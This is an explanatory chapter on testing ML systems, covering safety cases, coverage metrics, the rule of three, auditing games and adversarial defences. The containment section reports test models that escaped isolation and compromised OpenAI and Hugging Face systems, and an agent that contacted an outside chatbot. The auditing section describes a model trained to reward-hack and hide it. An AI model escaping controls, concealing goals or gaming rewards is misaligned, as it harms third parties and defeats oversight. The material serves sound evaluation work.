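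The hospital example shows why testing should cover the whole system. (All hospital numbers in this section are invented.) Without the classifier, radiologists miss five of every 100 pneumonia cases. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 and marks the other ten "clear". Radiologists recognise 88 of the flagged cases. If they read the "clear" cases carefully and catch eight, they find 96 in all, one more than without the classifier. If they skim and catch four, they find 92, three fewer than without it. The model's output is the same either way, so testing the model alone could not distinguish these outcomes.

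The hospital could spend the rest of its budget on labelling 5,000 more archive images or on a trial in the reading room. The extra images would narrow the margin of error on accuracy from 1.5 percentage points to 0.6. This would almost certainly not change the release decision, because the hospital would accept any accuracy above 90% and the present interval is 92.5% to 95.5%. The trial might change the decision, because it would show how radiologists treat the images marked "clear".

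Armed forces have worked this way for a long time. US law requires operational testing of major weapons, a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical military users can use the weapon effectively. In December 2024, the US Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, likewise has evaluators begin by asking the people affected what worries them. In its example of an educational chatbot, the worry is that users will rely on it too much, and the evaluators write this into a "context brief" that guides the later stages.

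### From the component to the system in use

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into three stages. At the component stage, testers examine the model alone. Besides metamorphic, differential and combinatorial testing, they can use fuzz testing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs to see what breaks. For the X-ray classifier, the inputs might include a blank image, a damaged file and a holiday photograph.

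The libraries a model runs on also need testing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe CRADLE, a tool whose developers compared three deep learning frameworks using 30 models and found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies. A supplier that moves its classifier from one framework to another should therefore check that its outputs stay the same.

At the integration and deployment stage, testers examine the model together with the software around it. The hospital would connect the classifier to the rest of the X-ray system and let radiologists work with it. After deployment, testers try to make sure the system keeps performing as intended while its surroundings change and engineers maintain or rebuild parts of it. A retrained model is a new component, so the stages repeat.

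Chandrasekaran and colleagues found plenty of research on the component stage but little on the other two, and they report that teams often resort to improvised testing. Supporters of whole-system testing therefore have the fewest established methods for the stages they care about most.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which panels of remote participants carry out tasks with commercial AI systems. The participants report how they used the tool, adapted it to another purpose or gave up on it, rather than labelling its outputs as right or wrong. The approach also includes a "metrics hub" that turns these accounts into evidence for people deciding whether to adopt the system.

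Companies can also find flaws by having their own staff use a model before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations, which was easier because no customer had the model yet.

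### Agreeing on requirements and recording the results

Testing a whole system takes people who often work apart. Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), in *MLTEing Models*, give the example of data scientists who deliver an accurate model that is far too slow for the product, because nobody told them how fast it had to be. Maffey and colleagues, who come from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University, propose a process called Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, or MLTE (pronounced "melt"). It has five steps:

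1. The developers and the model's future users agree on an accuracy goal and a way to measure it.
2. The developers test and revise the model until it beats an agreed baseline.
3. Both groups meet again, with the owners of the wider system, and agree on requirements beyond accuracy.
4. The developers test the model against those requirements.
5. Software compiles the results into a report that everyone can read.

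The second meeting is there because goals usually shift while a team is finding out what is possible. Its product is a specification, a list of properties that the model must have. MLTE sorts them into functionality, robustness and costs. A property such as "fast enough" is abstract, so the developers choose a measurement for it and write a validator, a small function that compares the measurement with the acceptable range. The hospital's report might contain these entries:

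| Category | Measurement | Acceptable | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of 100 pneumonia cases flagged | At least 90% | 92% | Pass |
| Robustness | Share of answers that change when the image is slightly darker | At most 2% | 1.1% | Pass |
| Costs | Time per image on the hospital's own server | At most 10 seconds | 14 seconds | Fail |

The hospital can buy a faster server, ask for a smaller model or accept 14 seconds. Accepting 14 seconds may be sensible, since no radiologist gets to an X-ray that quickly. But if the hospital keeps a copy of the original specification, anyone can see that it relaxed the limit after seeing the result, and can ask who approved the change.

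Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE empirically when they published it. The argument for it rests on well-documented failures of communication, not on evidence that teams using it release better systems.

MLTE assumes that participants already know what they want from the system. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework starts before those aims are settled. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation that works through them builds its own assessment, in which "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

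In the first stage, the hospital might state its objective as getting sick patients' scans read sooner without missing more cases. It would then construct the assessment. Waiting time, missed cases and radiologists' attention could each be a block. The events could be a test on archive images and a trial in the reading room, and the tools could include the queue's time records and a questionnaire. After running the events, the hospital would consider what the results mean for its objective. It might find that waiting times fell on weekdays but not at weekends, when the one radiologist on duty already reads every scan within the hour. The hospital could then use the classifier on weekdays only, an option that a pass mark alone would not have revealed.

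NIST offers no standard list of tests that every system must pass, because it considers uses and risks too varied. This leaves an inexperienced team with a lot of work. The comment period on the draft closed on 6 October, so the final version may give more help.

### A short safety case

A safety case turns the evidence into an argument that other people can check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" that other safety-critical industries use. Engineers have adapted them to machine learning. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is for arguing that a learned component is safe, and UL 4600, a US standard, requires the maker of a driverless vehicle to have a safety case for the whole vehicle.

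The hospital might begin with the **claim** that radiologists will miss no more pneumonia cases with the classifier than they do now. The claim applies only in a stated **context**: adult chest X-rays, the hospital's four brands of scanner, the current version of the model, and a radiologist who reads every image on the day it arrives. If the hospital buys a fifth brand of scanner, it has to revisit the argument.

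To gather evidence, the hospital runs a four-week trial. It mixes 800 known pneumonia cases from its archive into the radiologists' ordinary work, half with the classifier and half without. Radiologists miss 20 of the 400 cases without it (5%) and 16 of the 400 with it (4%). The one-point difference has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so the classifier could be preventing nearly four missed cases per 100 or causing nearly two. The trial doesn't establish the claim as worded, but it does support the weaker claim that the classifier causes no more than two extra missed cases per 100. The medical director must decide whether that is acceptable, given that the patients it flags now wait 40 minutes less.

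The trial also produces **counter-evidence**. Each half included 30 patients with pacemakers, and radiologists missed two of them without the classifier and six with it. A gap that small could be due to chance, but the training data contained few such patients, so there was reason to expect trouble. The hospital changes the context so that X-rays showing a pacemaker bypass the classifier. It should test this narrower claim on new cases rather than delete these patients from the trial and report the better figure, because any team can improve an average by removing whichever group did badly.

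Doubt remains about the radiologists, who knew they were in a trial and may pay less attention to "clear" images after a year. The hospital records this doubt and makes release conditional on monitoring. Each month it will slip known cases into the queue, and switch the classifier off if radiologists miss more than an agreed number of them.

An ordinary test report could contain the same figures, but the safety case also shows how the claim depends on each figure and assumption. For instance, a critic can see that the argument holds only if radiologists read every image on the day it arrives, and can ask whether they do so in January.

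OpenAI applies the idea to training as well as release. It thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

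OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the stages a model goes through. The table follows a report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). ("Alignment" here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
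| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation |

At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Internal deployment is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real work from its coding assistant to see how the model tends to behave. Before external deployment, it adds automated attacks and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. It also reviews monitoring alerts from internal use as evidence for the release decision.

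### What to settle before the first test

An organisation should set its acceptance thresholds before it sees the test results, and should specify whether they apply to the measured rate or the true rate. The hospital required the classifier to flag at least 90% of pneumonia cases, and it flagged 92 out of 100. With only 100 cases, the margin of error is 5.3 points, so the true rate could be as low as 87%. The classifier passes if the rule concerns the measured rate, but fails if the hospital wants to be confident that the true rate is at least 90%. Both rules are defensible, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the result will probably pick the one that lets it go ahead.

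Developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive this designation, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had already imposed its strictest security requirements on Astra in August, when it knew only that the model might qualify.

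A capability threshold gives developers an incentive to test badly, because a low score means fewer restrictions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment that addresses this by requiring tests that do not underestimate what the model can do. Another common commitment is to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

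The organisation also has to decide who may stop a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The company's September guidelines give individuals more power. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), they call for several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, and for each to be able to veto the training run. Under the guidelines, the managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

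These rules make it easier to stop than to continue, which offsets some of the pressure to meet a launch date. They do less about conflicts of interest, since every reviewer works for the company and may own shares in it. Outside testers help if they are free to report what they find. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols for this work cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These all matter because a tester who hopes for a job at the company, or needs its permission to publish, is not very independent.

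Suppliers should not have access to the test data either, and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which keeps its data private, is one way to arrange this. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), organisations can take part by submitting a model or supplying data. A data provider gets measurements of leading models on its own task without running the evaluation, and a model's developer learns how rival models do on the same data. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A hospital that supplied its own X-rays to a programme like this could compare suppliers without showing any of them the images, though it would still need its trial in the reading room.

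### Containing the model under test

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations themselves caused harm. The models being tested got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the cyber risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

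Reducing the safeguards made sense because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the most informative test of a dangerous ability is therefore also the one that most needs containment. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a company that asked for safety evidence only before a release would never have reviewed it.

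OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, put its largest planned run on hold, and strengthened isolation so that one compromised component should not be enough to reach the internet.

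OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest. It now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

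In a later, smaller incident on 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. Detection worked well, but the work should have stopped much sooner.

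OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to halt it. The models also stop if the central control fails. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before they cause another incident.

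Few organisations test models that can do this kind of damage, but containment is a sensible precaution for any agent with tools. If the hospital tests its booking agent on the live appointment system, a mistaken cancellation affects a real patient. The hospital should use a copy of the system with invented patients, check that the copy can't send messages to real ones, and decide in advance who will stop the test.

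### Arguments for decisions already made

Many critics of safety cases object that a written argument can be used to justify a decision management has already made. The people who write the case usually want the release to go ahead, and they choose which evidence to collect. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

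Marks, a consultant on technology risk, sees a milder version of this in ordinary companies, which can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Thresholds don't prevent this. Marks notes that NIST's draft cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the hospital pays its supplier by the share of pneumonia cases flagged, the supplier can lower the threshold until the classifier flags nearly everyone, which leaves the queue much as it was before the classifier was introduced.

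Supporters of a written case reply that managers can rationalise a decision without one, and that writing it down at least gives critics something to criticise. To make that criticism more likely to succeed, the hospital could fix its thresholds before the trial, ask someone with no stake in the project to write the counter-evidence, and require answers to the four questions that Marks recommends: what the team wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what it left untested. The last question is especially hard to answer as a formality.

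These precautions are reasonable, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work for AI. OpenAI has shown that it will stop training, but its August pause followed the July break-in and early signs of Astra's abilities, and its September pause followed another failure of containment. Neither pause shows that a safety case has ever persuaded a developer not to proceed. Secrecy makes the precautions harder for outsiders to judge. Even the US government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August 2026, was not public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

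An organisation can check its own record for warning signs. If the hospital's committee has approved all 40 of the safety cases it has seen, it may be approving them without proper scrutiny, or the project teams may have dropped their weak proposals before submitting them. The hospital could find out by testing the committee with a planted flaw, as *AuditBench* tests auditors. It could submit a safety case for an imaginary product whose trial included no patients over 80, although half of the hospital's pneumonia patients are that old. If nobody objects, the hospital has reason to review the 40 approvals.

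## How much testing is enough

Testers can always run one more test, but a committee can judge only the evidence it has when testing stops. Testers have proposed three main kinds of exit criterion for deciding when to stop: the tests have covered enough of the model or its inputs, enough tests have run without a failure, or the tests have found enough deliberately planted flaws. Security researchers would add a criterion based on how much effort attackers have put into trying to break the model.

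### Coverage in aviation software

Some of the strictest coverage rules apply to aircraft software. DO-178C, a standard that US and European regulators accept, ties the required coverage to the harm a failure could do. At the lowest level that requires structural coverage, tests must run every statement in the code. One level up, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Where a failure could be catastrophic, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

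The leap-year function has one decision with three conditions: whether the year is divisible by 4, by 100 and by 400.

| Year | Divisible by 4 | Divisible by 100 | Divisible by 400 | Leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1900 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each year differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the result changes every time, so these four tests achieve full MC/DC.

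A leap-year check written by a programmer who forgot the rule about centuries has only one condition, divisibility by 4. Testing it with the years 2023 and 2024 gives complete coverage but misses the flaw, because coverage measures only the code that exists. DO-178C guards against this by having developers derive their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests did not reach.

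### Neuron coverage

A neural network, the usual kind of model for reading X-rays, consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron is a small calculation that turns numbers from earlier layers into one output. Code coverage reveals little about a network because nearly every input runs through the same lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs could run all the code of their networks while strongly activating fewer than 34% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead:

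coverage(*T*, *t*) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (number of neurons).

Here *T* is the set of test inputs and *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the formula with a network of six neurons. For one input, four neurons have outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 4/6 (67%) at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 (17%) at a threshold of 0.75. If a second input pushed two other neurons above 0.75, coverage at that threshold would rise to 3/6 (50%).

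DeepXplore is also a tool for generating tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled input *x* that all of them place in the same class *c*. It picks one network *j* and a neuron *n* that no test has activated, then alters the input step by step to increase

Σ*ₖ*≠*ⱼ* *Fₖ*(*x*)[*c*] − *λ*₁*Fⱼ*(*x*)[*c*] + *λ*₂*fₙ*(*x*).

*Fₖ*(*x*)[*c*] is network *k*'s confidence that the input belongs to class *c*, and *fₙ*(*x*) is the neuron's output. The first two terms favour inputs on which network *j* disagrees with the others, and the third favours inputs that activate the neuron. The two *λ*s set the balance between the terms. Constraints keep the inputs realistic, for example by allowing the tool only to brighten or darken a photograph.

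Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks. From 2,000 starting inputs for each network, the tool produced between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused a disagreement. In one case, a self-driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but when the picture was slightly darker, it turned right, into the guardrail.

These failures are worth knowing about, but they don't show that neuron coverage helped find them, because the tool also searched directly for disagreements. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the early successes probably came more from this kind of search for errors than from high coverage.

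### Coverage and the flaws that tests find

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage fool networks more often. They added a reward for coverage to two standard adversarial attacks and varied its strength, producing 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results. Only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and how often the networks were fooled, and 33 showed a negative one.

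The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% with no reward for coverage to 35% with the largest reward. Part of this fall is unsurprising, since a search with two goals often does worse on each, but it is still a good reason not to generate tests by maximising coverage. The altered images also tended to look less natural, and the networks could favour some answers over others. In one experiment with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, raising coverage by about 40% made the network answer "8" for 45% of the images, because eights activate more neurons than other digits.

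In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reply to part of this criticism by arguing that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. A test set made up entirely of odd cases may find many flaws while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. This reasonably defends coverage as a measure of breadth, but it weakens the case for using it to decide when to stop testing, because a tester who reached 100% coverage would still know little about how many flaws remained.

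Some newer measures have no upper limit, so testers can't aim for 100%. Kim and colleagues examine one called NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. The score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

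Research on language models has also not shown neuron coverage to be a good measure of testing. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either altered inputs that caused errors or altered inputs that the model still got right. Averaged over several models and coverage measures, the inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the others did, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new.

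For BERT, a language model from 2018, the original 5,000 inputs had already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold. A tester waiting for full coverage would have stopped there without seeing any failures, although altered versions of the same inputs made the model fail. Ren and colleagues found that coverage usually rose with the diversity of a test set, so low coverage could be a sign that the inputs are too similar. The models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best, but what a covered neuron means would be no clearer in a larger model. Outside testers can't measure coverage on a closed model because they can't see its neurons.

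### Coverage of input combinations

Testers can instead count combinations of conditions in the input, as the hospital did when it chose twelve X-ray conditions that covered every pair of values. The list of combinations is finite, and a gap in it is easy to interpret, such as "no test of a pacemaker patient lying down". Kim and colleagues describe an automated version called input domain coverage, in which a separate network reduces each input to a small set of features and the tester counts the combinations of features that the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

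That makes it more promising than neuron coverage, but full coverage means only that the tests included every combination on the list. Even after testing every pair of the conditions it named, the hospital could not claim that the model rarely fails under those conditions, or that it handles an implant missing from the list.

### Counting tests without a failure

A claim about how often a model fails requires a sample of the inputs it will meet in use. Suppose each test has the same unknown chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

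(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if the hospital checks 3,000 drafts and finds no dangerous error, it can say with 95% confidence that the model makes such an error in fewer than one draft in 1,000.

To show that the rate of dangerous errors is below one in a million, the hospital would need 3 million drafts without one. A model whose true rate was exactly one in a million would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and a model ten times safer would still have a 26% chance of failing it. If the developer then repaired the model, the hospital would, strictly speaking, have to start counting again, because the earlier drafts came from a different model.

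The failure rate in Carlini and colleagues' example, a system that fails once in a billion inputs, is even harder to measure by testing. The system would almost certainly pass a million random tests, but the rule of three would then support an upper limit of three failures per million, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. The US has roughly 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 270 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than that. Showing that they were better would take more driving. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the difference would exceed its margin of error after about 7 billion miles. If it were 5% lower, that would take about 130 billion miles.

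In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that developers would need to test-drive autonomous vehicles for hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they were safe. Even under aggressive assumptions, the test fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

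Counting more common events, such as crashes, is much quicker. In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Peter Bishop read from one of its graphs that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban roads would not meet that requirement. A low crash rate is also only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid minor collisions and still handle a rare, deadly situation badly.

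Developers also have other evidence about a car's safety before its first test mile. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor argues that test miles should add to that evidence, though confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car causes either one death per billion miles or 20. If engineers were 90% sure that it was the safer kind, 100 million miles without a death would make them 98% sure. If they started at 50%, the same miles would bring them only to 87%. Any disagreement would then be about whether the engineers had good reason for their initial confidence.

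The rule of three also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the radiologists checking the hospital's 3,000 drafts catch only half of the dangerous errors, finding none supports an upper limit of two per 1,000 drafts instead of one. The hospital therefore needs to know what share of dangerous errors its radiologists catch.

### Planting flaws

Programmers assess their tests by planting bugs, a practice called mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If no test fails on a copy, the tests have missed that change, and their mutation score is lower as a result.

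Suppose one copy of the leap-year function lacks the exception for centuries, another lacks the 400-year rule, and a third checks for divisibility by 2 instead of 4. The test for 1900 catches the first and the test for 2000 catches the second. The third passes all four tests, even though they achieved full MC/DC on the original program. It gets 2023 right but 2022 wrong, which the tests missed because the tester had assumed the program would treat all ordinary non-leap years alike. Adding 2022 to the tests raises the mutation score from two out of three to three out of three.

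Researchers have adapted the method to neural networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepMutation, which can alter a trained model without retraining it. But a small numerical change inside a network may have no noticeable effect, or may change a few answers for no clear reason. So someone has to give a model a particular kind of bad behaviour to find out whether testers can detect it.

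In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from its training process by exploiting faults in the scoring, and to hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This shows that people can find this kind of flaw, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams couldn't repeat the game with that model because they now knew the answer.

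*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can start each run afresh. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

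The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. A tester who tried a method only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate how well it works. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so newer agents may do better. But flaws that arise by accident in training could also be harder to find than planted ones.

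### False alarms and unplanted flaws

An auditor could detect every planted flaw by reporting everything as a flaw, so a fair test also needs models without planted flaws. Liu and Yang (2026) included such models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each and could see their predictions but not their internal workings.

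GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversed risk factor. A conventional program written for the purpose found all 24. Its programmers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and the prompt for GPT-6 Astra named the same three, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that its prompt didn't name.

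The false alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described real behavior that was too slight to pass. Another 15% of the 1,089 described behavior that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. A hospital would therefore have to check each reported problem before rejecting a model because of it. A program can do this by querying the model again.

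A tester who knows an auditor's detection rate can work out how much a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a certain kind of flaw, and the auditor never raises false alarms. If the auditor finds 96% of such flaws, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. If the auditor finds only 35.5%, the chance falls to about 14%. This calculation applies only to flaws that are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

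### Choosing an exit criterion

Researchers could compare these exit criteria by recording each released system's coverage, the number of tests it passed and the auditors' detection rate, then checking which best predicted the flaws that users later found. The studies described here used substitutes for those flaws. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Liu and Yang and *AuditBench* used deliberately planted flaws. Current evidence gives testers no good reason to wait for high neuron coverage before they stop testing, but it would belong in exit criteria if it predicted later failures even among systems that had passed equally many tests.

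The hospital can combine the other methods. It first uses the list of input combinations to look for untested conditions. It then slips 50 drafts with dangerous errors among the 3,000 that its radiologists are checking. They catch 45 of the planted errors and find no others. If they are equally good at catching real ones, the limit on the model's dangerous error rate is 3/(3,000 × 0.9), or about 1.1 per 1,000. With only 50 planted errors, the radiologists' detection rate is uncertain and could be as low as 78%, which would raise the limit to 1.3 per 1,000.

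If the hospital needs fewer than one dangerous error in a million drafts, it can't practically test enough drafts to confirm that rate. It would instead have to make each error less dangerous, for instance by having a radiologist read every image before seeing the draft, and then test whether radiologists do so.

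## Can a defence be judged by a fixed set of tests

Under NIST's definition, a test follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, so two laboratories that test the same product should reach the same verdict. Testers who invent a new attack for every defence can't guarantee this, because their results depend on their skill and time. Many security researchers accept less repeatable results because, they argue, a defence that passes a fixed set of attacks may resist only those attacks. They have been gathering evidence for this since at least 2017.

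### Early defences for image models

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from the first seven papers on spotting altered images before a classifier acts on them. They tried each method against three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how its designers had trained it but had no copy of it.

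Six of the ten defences worked much less well than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits trained to put altered images in a category of their own. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time and needed changes to the images only about 10% larger. A designer who tested it only against unaware attackers would have reported an almost perfect detector.

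The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, like the marketplace's brightness-level defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the limits that each paper set for the attacker.

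Adversarial training held up under attack. Developers using this method generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. One such model still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly when attacked, consistent with its designers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues point out that attackers have the easier task, because they need to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none. A fixed list of attacks can therefore show that a defence is bad, but passing the list is much weaker evidence that the defence is good.

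### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers responded to these results by testing new defences with attacks designed for them. Almost no one did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had made the defences any better. They selected thirteen from leading conferences and got past all of them with techniques that were already well known.

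Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they published the result for every defence they picked. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

One of the thirteen defences combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong answers, so that a change that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range.

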